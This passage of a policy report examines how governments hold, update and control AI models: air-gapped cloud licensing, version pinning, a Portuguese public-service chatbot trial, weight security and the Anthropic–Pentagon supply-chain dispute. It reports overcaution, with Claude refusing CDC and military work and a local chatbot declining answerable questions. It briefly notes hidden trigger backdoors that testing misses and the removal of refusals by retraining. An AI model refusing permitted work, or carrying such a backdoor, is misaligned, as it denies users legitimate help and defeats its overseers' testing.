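In the first week, caseworkers would notice nothing, because the management software and the model run inside the agency's building and neither needs to contact Microsoft. The agency would lose technical support and access to new downloads, so its administrators should check at once that they have copies of everything needed to rebuild the system. The installation files exceed 250 gigabytes, and a separate file of less than one kilobyte contains the licensing information. According to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, the installation cannot be activated without that small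 file, so an agency that lost it might be unable to use even a full backup of the installation files.

The ordinary, connected version of Azure Local would fare worse, although it too runs on the agency's own servers. It must synchronise with Microsoft's cloud at least once every 30 days. If it misses that deadline, existing virtual machines keep running but the agency cannot create new ones, according to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*. Applications built on Azure's container service, which packages software to run in many copies, could stop working because their security certificates last 30 days. Microsoft warns that the agency may have to delete and rebuild these applications.

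By month 3 the air-gapped system would have missed about three monthly releases, including any security fixes they contained. The air gap keeps out attackers on the internet, but an infected drive or a dishonest employee can still get past it. One failed GPU could also stop the assistant if the model needs all eight in the agency's only server, and American export rules might cover the replacement. Changes in benefits rules would cause less trouble because the agency can add the new rules to the documents the assistant searches.

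A year after being cut off, the agency would be well outside the support window, since Microsoft's customers may be no more than six months behind the current release, according to DeMichillie. Its licence would also have run out, because Microsoft sells it for a year at a time. Microsoft's purchasing guide and FAQ mention renewal but do not specify whether the system keeps running, loses functions or stops if the licence is not renewed. An agency cut off in the tenth month of its term would reach the renewal date only about two months later.

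If replacing the system took as long as the estimated handover of DigiD's platform, the agency would have to start in week 1, while everything still worked. A contract could give the agency more time by stating that the software continues to run after the term ends if the supplier cannot lawfully renew it. The agency could also buy spare parts in advance and keep an open-weight model that it has already tested on the same hardware.

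Google's terms are less clear on the licence. In its datasheet, Google describes the air-gapped system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", but that does not promise a perpetual licence. Security fixes still come from Google. On 27 March, Google (2026) released a version of its smaller air-gapped appliance with an operating system image apparently dated 17 January, so even a customer in good standing may receive some fixes ten weeks late.

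### Evidence for continued operation

The evidence for the suppliers' claims comes mostly from the suppliers themselves. Phillips, a Microsoft executive, says customers can run critical systems and large AI models with no cloud connection, though Microsoft offers the large models only to "qualified customers". CISPE, a trade body for European cloud providers, welcomed the disconnected Azure Local service and wanted to test it, according to TechRadar's *European users can now run a fully disconnected Azure Local service*. No independent test of the service over a long disconnection appears to be public.

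Independent commentary gives some reason for caution. A March 2026 Computer Weekly article cited Microsoft's own list of known faults, in which the container service failed completely in air-gapped installations. It also described a limit of 16 servers, with larger versions requiring a permanent connection. Techzine's *Microsoft scales up Azure Local to a sovereign cloud, or does it?* reports that Microsoft has since raised the limit to thousands of servers. But the article describes customers who still use Microsoft's cloud services, so the change may not help a disconnected site. In July, Gaynor's *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* (2026) still found the requirements burdensome and recommended that only organisations already committed to Azure Local consider the disconnected version. Gaynor and DeMichillie work for Directions on Microsoft, an analyst firm independent of Microsoft.

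Google's air-gapped product has won contracts from the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the German armed forces. These customers may well have tested it thoroughly, but other agencies cannot read the results. S3NS offers better public evidence, because its SecNumCloud certificate covers its ability to operate on its own. A published trial in which the service ran for months without Google's updates would be stronger evidence than the certificate.

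A convincing trial would cover the failures in the example above. The tester would withhold updates for a year, replace a failed GPU from stock, rebuild the system from backup and let the licence expire. With the supplier's agreement, an agency could test the licence expiry much sooner by moving the clock forward on a spare installation.

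## Who holds, updates and retires the model

An air-gapped installation keeps running the model the agency installed, but the supplier's licence may still limit how long the agency can use that model, whether it may alter it and how closely it can examine it. These limits depend largely on who holds a copy of the weights and can run it. A government can leave the weights with the developer, arrange for a closed model's weights to sit in a government environment, run open weights itself or through a contractor, or pay public institutions to train a model.

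### Four forms of custody

The table describes common terms, though individual contracts differ.

| | Developer keeps the weights | Closed weights in a government environment | Open weights run by the state or its contractor | Model trained with public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change behaviour | Developer | Developer writes new versions; provider or agency installs them | Agency or contractor | Public developer writes new versions; agency can alter its own copy |
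| Pin a version | Agency, while the developer offers that version | Agency, until the provider retires it or the licence ends | Agency, indefinitely | Agency, indefinitely |
| Retire the model | Developer | Provider, or the agency if air-gapped | Agency | Agency, for its own copy |
| Inspect it | By testing its answers | By testing it in isolation | By testing it and examining the weights | Also by examining the training data, if published |
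| Keep fine-tuned copies | Usually only on the developer's servers | Inside the environment, while the licence lasts | Yes | Yes |

Pinning a version means fixing the exact weights that answer an agency's requests. Developers of hosted models often offer dated versions alongside a general name that always refers to the newest. If the benefits agency's software uses the general name, the model that drafts its letters changes whenever the developer releases a new version. Using a dated version prevents this until the developer withdraws it.

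In a government environment, an agency's control over model versions depends on who installs the updates. Microsoft installs them in Azure Government, whereas staff who run an air-gapped system can test each update before installing it.

Fine-tuning often produces a small file of adjustments, called an adapter, that works only with the base model it was trained on. GSA's contract clause on AI addresses who owns the adapter, but even if the benefits agency does, it might be unable to use the adapter after the developer withdraws the base model. The agency should therefore keep its fine-tuning examples so that it can fine-tune a successor model.

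A contractor that runs open weights for an agency holds most of the powers in the third column unless the contract requires it to hand over a working copy. Bayes Impact, a nonprofit that builds AI software for public bodies, addresses this by publishing its platform under a licence that lets customers take it over. According to Bayes Impact's *Sovereign AI for public services*, some government partners cannot send citizens' data to an outside model. Its engineers run two open-weight models of 24 and 27 billion parameters on dedicated servers. Assessing their own product, they judge these models good enough to answer from approved documents and fill in forms.

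A model's licence can also limit who may host it. The French company Mistral AI released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence allows further training and commercial use, but anyone offering the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence. An agency could run it for its own caseworkers. A contractor hosting it for several agencies, or a central department like France's DINUM, would need to ask Mistral whether that counts as a service to others. Mistral released the previous model, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction.

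### Why updates and retirements matter

Suppose two claimants with the same condition send the benefits agency almost identical medical evidence. On Monday the assistant summarises the first file and mentions night-time seizures. The developer updates the model on Wednesday, and on Thursday the assistant leaves the seizures out of the second summary. A caseworker relies on that summary and refuses the second claim. Nobody decided to treat them differently, and the agency may never find out why it happened if it did not record the model version.

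The refused claimant appeals several months later. To explain the decision, the agency needs the summary, the question, the documents the assistant retrieved, the instructions it ran under and the model version. These records show what happened in one case. To find out how often the same model left out seizures, the agency has to run it again on other files, which is impossible once the developer has retired the model. The agency may then correct only the claims of people who appeal.

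Pinning the weights does not guarantee identical answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and small numerical differences between runs can change an answer even when the agency turns that randomness off. A provider may also change the filters or instructions around a pinned model. Singh and Sengupta write that further training on users' feedback can shift a model's behaviour over time. For example, if an agency's caseworkers consistently rate short summaries highly and the agency trains the model on those ratings, the model may begin to omit evidence.

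The agency can test a new version on past cases before accepting it, but a convincing test takes time. If the model makes no serious error in 300 randomly chosen cases, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. For a service that sends 100,000 letters a year, a 1 per cent error rate would mean 1,000 faulty letters. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so testing 3,000 cases without a serious error would lower it to 0.1 per cent. At ten minutes a case, that would take one person about 13 working weeks, which is longer than Microsoft's minimum notice of 60 days.

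Suppliers have good reasons to retire models. Old versions occupy chips that could serve newer ones, and new versions often correct errors and resist known attacks better. A frozen model repeats its mistakes, and an agency that keeps using it after a better version appears has to justify that choice. A sensible contract would let both versions run side by side for several months and let the agency rerun the old one for appeals.

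A developer that publishes a model's weights may still deprecate it within a year. Mistral launched Large 3 on 2 December 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists it as deprecated on 31 October 2026, with Large 4 as the replacement, but gives no shut-off date. An agency using the hosted version should still plan to move. An agency that downloaded Large 3 can keep running it but should not expect further fixes.

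### How much memory a copy needs

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how precisely the chips store them:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 30 billion parameters, or weights, needs about 30 GB if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (one byte). Storing each in 4 bits, a technique called quantisation, halves this to 15 GB but can make the model less accurate.

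Every active conversation also takes up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for each token, a word or part of a word. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, each of 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, or about 0.33 MB per token in total. A conversation of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 3.3 GB, and a hundred such conversations at once take about 330 GB, compared with 35 GB for the weights at 4 bits each.

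Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, so it needs about 1,050 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter. It activates only a few specialised parts for each token, about 50 billion parameters in total, but the rest must stay in memory because the next token may need them. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts the published 8-bit files at 1,060 GB and a mostly 4-bit version at 610 GB. The table shows how much memory remains for conversations on a server with eight NVIDIA chips.

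| Chip | Total memory | Left with 8-bit weights | Left with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 68 GB | 518 GB |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 380 GB | 830 GB |
| B300 | 2,100 GB | 1,040 GB | 1,490 GB |

The H200 server has less usable space than the 68 GB figure suggests. The setup guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, puts the load at about 137 GB of each chip's 141 GB, so it spreads the 8-bit version over two H200 servers. Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, fits on one, according to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. An agency that bought an H200 server for Large 3 would need a second one less than a year later to run that model's successor at the same precision. The agency could instead use the 4-bit version, which Mistral says loses no accuracy on its own tests, though the format suits newer chips better.

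Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that the model also runs on an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens per second. That speed would be enough for one official but too slow for an office.

Running such a large model rarely saves money. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists a price of $0.70 per million tokens sent to the hosted model and $2.10 per million it generates. At those prices, the benefits agency would pay about $800 a year to draft 100,000 letters, each using 10,000 tokens of evidence and 500 tokens of text. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server with eight chips would have to generate about 17,000 tokens per second around the clock to match Mistral's price, which implies a rent of roughly $94,000 a month. The agency would be paying for control, which a smaller model would also give it for much less.

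### A trial on Portuguese public services

Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon tested whether a smaller model is good enough for a real government service. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, they compared their own chatbot with the virtual assistant on gov.pt, Portugal's public services portal. A large technology company supplies that assistant, which opened in January 2025 and answers questions about more than 2,300 services, from passports to pensions. The team collected about 2,300 pages from the portal and built its chatbot to run on local machines.

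When a user asks a question, the rival first finds up to ten relevant page titles, and the model classifies whether the question is about public services. If it is, the system retrieves up to three documents and the model writes an answer from them. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the question is outside the system's field, with a suggestion to rephrase it. Supplying documents with each question in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

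The team tried six open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Two, the Gervásio models, are versions of Meta's Llama that the university had trained further on Portuguese. The team ran the larger models at 4-bit precision and limited each conversation to 10,000 tokens so that a 70-billion-parameter model would fit in about 48 GB of memory.

They wrote 146 test questions. The portal had answers to 125 of them. Another 12 had nothing to do with public services, such as a request for a cod recipe, and 9 sounded plausible but had no answer on the portal, such as how to reclaim the cost of a tarot reading. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce a longer, chattier version of each question and edited the results. Llama 3.3 70B scored each answer from 0 to 5 on how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. A separate test used 61 questions that a public service should decline,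 such as a request to diagnose depression.

| System | Direct questions (0–5) | Longer questions (0–5) | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with RAG | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Qwen 32B | 3.31 | 3.10 | 90% |
| Mistral 24B | 3.25 | 3.24 | 86% |
| Gervásio 8B with RAG | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |
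| Gervásio 8B | 2.56 | 2.48 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.54 | 2.35 | 84% |

The best local system roughly matched the commercial one. Its lead of 0.12 on direct questions is too small to mean much without a measure of statistical uncertainty, which Branco and colleagues do not report. Access to the documents raised the large Gervásio model's score on direct questions by 0.61, while extra training on Portuguese raised it by 0.24 over plain Llama. An agency with a limited budget should probably organise its documents before it pays for fine-tuning. But the 8-billion-parameter model still scored below 3 with the documents, so a very small model may not be enough.

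The local system's main fault was excessive caution. It scored zero on 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered because it wrongly classified them as outside its field. This is safer than inventing an answer, but a citizen asking about a pension would still get no help. The system also recognised only 86 per cent of the unrelated and unanswerable questions as such.

The team ran the load tests on one machine with ten NVIDIA L40 chips. With two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and 100 simultaneous users, 95 per cent of requests for 100 tokens finished within 30 seconds. With 500 users, that time rose to 89 seconds. A single copy spread over all ten chips failed at 500 users. An 8-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds for 100 users and 15 seconds for 500, so the agency has to trade quality against waiting time. A benefits letter of 400 tokens might take around two minutes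 on the large model at busy times. A caseworker could tolerate that wait more easily than a citizen using a chat window.

Branco and colleagues conclude that the costs are "comfortably within reach" of government agencies, but they give no figure in euros. Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Ten L40 chips running at their rated 300 watts use about 26,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which comes to around €5,300 at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The larger costs would be the machine, a spare in case it fails, and staff to maintain the system and update its documents. Without those figures and the price of the gov.pt contract, the study supports the claim that the system is viable much better than the claim that it is affordable.

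The marking is another weakness. The university built its winning system from the model that marked the answers, so the marks may have been biased towards familiar phrasing. But the model gave its own unaided answers only 3.29, which suggests that any such bias was limited. People did not mark the answers, and closeness to a reference text is only a rough measure of whether advice is correct. The questions also came from the pages that the local system searched, which favours systems using RAG.

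The comparison covers one commercial assistant on one day, 2 October 2025, when the team typed its questions into the public website. The Portuguese agency responsible for gov.pt was a research partner. The trial tested general questions from the public, which are easier than the benefits agency's task of applying rules to a person's medical file. Even so, it is useful evidence that an agency can replace a supplier's chatbot for a well-defined job.

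### Apertus, a publicly trained model

The Lisbon team started from Meta's weights, but ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained their model, Apertus, from scratch. They released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40 per cent of them in languages other than English, using up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips in the publicly funded Alps supercomputer.

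Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and commonly estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the larger Apertus model, this is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about three times as much for GPT-4, released in 2023. Apertus is therefore a serious model, though trained with much less compute than the leading companies use.

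Apertus's developers published its weights under Apache 2.0, along with the training code, intermediate versions and the means to reconstruct the training data. The training data excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including text collected before they opted out. An agency that finds an outdated benefits rule in the model's answers can search the training data for its source, which it cannot do with most open-weight models.

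Agencies that use a publicly trained model still have to maintain it. At release, the developers advised users to check every six months for a filter that would remove personal data from the model's answers following deletion requests. Without the filter, an agency's model could reveal data that someone had asked the developers to delete. The agency would also depend on the universities and their public funding for any successor.

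Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered Apertus to business customers from the model's launch. Swiss public bodies can obtain it from a domestic provider or run it themselves, but this does not show how many use it in live services. The Portuguese trial gives more direct evidence of how a local model performs on a public service's own questions.

Singh and Sengupta's planning model may help explain why few countries could repeat the Swiss project cheaply. They express a country's control over models as M = min(1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC). x is spending on models, and a is how effectively the country turns that spending into capacity. D and C are its data and computing capacities, each from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly they reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5 and D is 0.8, raising C from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the last term from 0.08 to 0.32. Switzerland already had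 a supercomputer, so its spending on a model achieved more. The equation is an assumption about how these investments combine, and the numbers here are illustrative.

### What capability the agency gives up

Agencies that hold their own model weights usually have to accept a less capable model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge in its Intelligence Index. In September 2026 Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and claimed the lead among open models. According to news.at, Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model but acknowledges that Chinese ones are ahead.

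A gap in points does not translate directly into time. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that still held, an agency would lose little by waiting for open weights. But the agency's practical lag may be longer, because the strongest open-weight models are often too large for the one or two servers a department can afford.

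How much the lag matters depends on the task. The Llama model behind the Lisbon system was about ten months old when the team tested it against the gov.pt assistant, and the two performed about equally well. The lag may matter much more to an agency that needs a model to find inconsistencies across hundreds of pages of medical evidence. That agency could use its own model for routine letters and a closed model in a government environment for the hardest files, but it would then have to test and secure two systems.

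### Protecting the weights from theft

Closed-model developers have a security argument for keeping custody of the weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to train away its refusals. Each additional site with a copy gives thieves another target, and an ordinary department's server room may be easier to break into than a leading developer's data centre.

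*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 protects against amateurs and level 2 against professional but opportunistic hackers. Level 3 covers criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, and level 5 the most capable agencies' highest-priority operations. Google DeepMind adopted the scale in its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, which recommends levels 2 to 4 as the company's models reach more dangerous capabilities.

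A large model takes longer to steal, which gives defenders some time. Copying the 1,060 GB of Large 4 over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.4 hours. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy takes almost ten days, during which monitoring staff may notice it. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is only 35 GB, and a thief could copy it over the faster connection in about five minutes.

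The case against giving governments closed weights is weaker for defence and intelligence agencies, whose air-gapped systems may be better protected than a commercial cloud. Confidential computing can add protection at either kind of site, but it is not enough on its own against a state. The developer's concern is more reasonable for the benefits agency, and a closed model may be safer in a government cloud region run by an experienced provider.

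When a model's weights are open, the base model is already public, so there is nothing to steal, but the developer cannot recall it from anyone who misuses it. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier. According to news.at, Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests in the company's own tests. However, users who hold the weights may be able to remove those refusals through further training. An agency that has fine-tuned a model on past decision letters should still guard its version as carefully as the letters.

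## Who decides what the model may be used for

A developer that hands over a model's weights can no longer switch the model off, but it can still restrict what the customer does with it. If the benefits agency wants its assistant to search claimants' social media posts for signs of fraud, the supplier's usage policy may forbid this, the model may refuse, and the contract may determine whether the agency or the supplier prevails.

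### Usage policies, refusals and contract clauses

A usage policy is a list of forbidden uses that customers agree to. If the agency breaks it, the supplier can end the contract or sue, but it has to find out first. With a trained refusal, the developer has adjusted the model's weights so that it declines certain requests. This works even in an air-gapped system where the supplier sees nothing, but the model may also refuse legitimate work. Contract clauses can restrict either party. The agency might promise to follow the supplier's policy, or the supplier might promise not to apply it to the agency.

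Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, combined trained behaviour with a usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore could not technically enforce its usage policy on the military or directly see whether the military followed it.

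Refusals have caused problems for civilian agencies too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the CDC's work. The benefits agency could have a similar problem if the model refuses to summarise a claimant's file that describes drug use or a suicide attempt. Testing on past cases should reveal this before the service opens. The agency could then ask for a version with fewer refusals, choose another model or, if it holds the weights, try to train the refusals away.

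### GSA's two drafts of a standard clause

GSA has tried to settle such conflicts in advance through a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Contractors objected, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. The table compares the two drafts, and its account of the June draft relies mainly on *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, by the law firm Venable.

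| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts under which a language model processes government data, with some exceptions |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
| Refusals | No refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | No such rule in Venable's summary |
| Conflicting terms | The clause overrides the supplier's terms | Not among the changes Venable lists |
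| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Allowed, subject to tests for foreign government control |
| Ownership | Government owns its data and custom developments | Government owns its data; contractors keep their own intellectual property |

Under the draft March licence, a supplier could not have forbidden the fraud search if it was lawful. The order of precedence, the rule on which document applies when two conflict, would have overridden any ban in the supplier's own terms. But the draft also let the parties revise the licence for an individual order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have kept some restrictions.

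The rule on refusals was harder to apply. GSA said the system must not refuse on the basis of the supplier's policies, but that this did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. If a filter caused the refusal, the supplier could comply by removing it. If the refusal came from training, the supplier could argue that it had no duty to change anything, while the agency could argue that the system had still refused. The agency could suspend use of the system in either case, but the fraud search would still not be done.

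Under the June licence, each order determines the permitted uses. An order for drafting decision letters would not cover the fraud search. The agency could write a broader order, and the supplier could decline it. The licence also covers only commercially available features unless the contract specifies otherwise, which probably lets suppliers keep the safeguards in the products they sell to everyone. Both drafts make the licence irrevocable while the work lasts, so an agency would have a legal claim against a supplier that withdraws, but the claim would not keep a hosted model running.

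The March ban on foreign AI covered any component that a non-US entity had developed, so an American contractor could not have built a service on Mistral's models or on Apertus, even on American servers. Venable concludes that GSA appears to have dropped the ban. The June draft rules out models that a foreign government controls and models that an adversary government develops, manages or operates. It also requires that no foreign government can compel disclosure of the data. This requirement reflects a concern much like Europe's about the CLOUD Act. On a strict reading, it might exclude some American suppliers, because the EU's e-evidence regulation applies to any provider that serves the EU market.

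Ownership matters most to agencies that fine-tune. The March draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff enter or the system produces, and of all custom developments, including fine-tuned models, while the supplier kept the base model. The benefits agency would therefore own an adapter trained on its decision letters, and the supplier could not use the letters to improve products for other customers. When the contract ended, the supplier would have to delete the adapter unless the government directed otherwise, so the agency would need to export it first.

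The March draft also asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to run a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. At ten minutes a case, one tester could check about 1,000 past cases in 30 days. If none showed a serious error, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 0.3 per cent. That is a useful check for a small service, but the commitment is weak because suppliers need only make a reasonable effort to provide the overlap.

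GSA's revised clause, issued in June, also caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system and requires written notice and a chance to fix problems before an agency terminates for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but objected to duties that contractors would have to pass on to the developers of open-weight models, calling them unworkable (PSC, 2026). The objection is sound, because a developer that has published its weights may have no contract with the firm that runs them and little reason to sign one. The firm running the model could take on more of the testing and documentation itself.

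The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August, so it bound no contractor. GSA (2026) had sought the comments before deciding what to do next. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) lists a deviation (an authorised departure from the usual acquisition rules) or formal rulemaking as the possible routes. Until GSA adopts a final text, an agency has to negotiate its own terms on permitted uses.

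### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 and Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting and obtained FedRAMP High approval. In July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

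The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI gateway. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any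 lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the Defense Production Act, a law he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly declined on 26 February.

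On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal papers followed on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors.

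Negotiations still continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close". Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

### One company, two designations

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and each led to a different court. Anthropic (2026) explains this split in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

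| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for the conduct | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency may delay for urgent national security reasons |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
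| Outcome | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither authorises a general ban on doing business with the supplier.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In Washington, on 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war. The § 4713 designation therefore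 remained in force for the next several months, while the § 3252 designation stayed blocked.

### Whether Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. This would be a serious danger if the model ran on the developer's servers, but the Pentagon ran Claude Gov on systems that Anthropic could not reach.

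Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector told the California court that the company has no role in deployment after it supplies a model to the Pentagon or the Pentagon's main contractor. They said Anthropic cannot see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. They also said that the weights do not change on their own, and that an update means training a whole new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

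This evidence came from an interested party, but the government did not dispute it. By the summer, the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere remotely and was arguing instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model on its intended tasks and decides when to install it.

Testing offers less protection against this than her answer suggests. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it meets a rare combination of words, and a tester who never tried that combination would see nothing wrong, however many ordinary cases they ran. The government's worry about new versions therefore has a technical basis, but it applies equally to every supplier of a closed model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models.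 Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

| Power | Who held it for Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|
| Read the data | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic could not see prompts |
| Change the model | Anthropic, by training a new version; the Pentagon decided whether to install it |
| Stop the service | The Pentagon and its contractors; Anthropic could decline to supply later versions |
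| Decide who may use it, and for what | The Pentagon in practice; Anthropic by contract |

### The California judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. The measures came the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Michael's memo listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin thought Michael's optimistic email of 4 March made little sense if the Pentagon believed it was dealing with a saboteur. She also noted that officials had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model.

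She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before the ban. A short exchange could have corrected the mistake about remote access. She read the definition in § 3252 as covering covert acts such as sabotage, so Anthropic's open refusal to accept a contract term did not meet it. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, although the law required them to.

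The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The order was the most far-reaching part of the case, because it would have forced a cloud company with a single military contract to stop selling Claude to its private customers.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision and the word "manipulate"

A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority focused on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, so the company's inability to reach the model afterwards did not decide the case. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. According to the majority, these restrictions had stopped government users more than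 once, and a disagreement over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

The definition in § 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that the law covered the risk from Claude. This implies that a developer can "manipulate" a system by openly training it to withhold something the customer wants. The wording gives this broad reading some support, because "any person" need not be an enemy and "manipulate" does not always mean acting in secret.

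The difficulty with such a reading is that almost any developer might meet the definition, because every leading commercial model refuses some requests. The main limit on the power would then be the agency head's duty to show necessity and consider less intrusive measures, and the judges were reluctant to second-guess military judgments.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its summary, she argues that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is almost certainly a slip, since that was the majority's view. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026) and called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US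 panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026). Those remarks suggest that she reads "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, a supplier would meet the definition only if it had some hostile purpose, and a published usage policy would not be enough.

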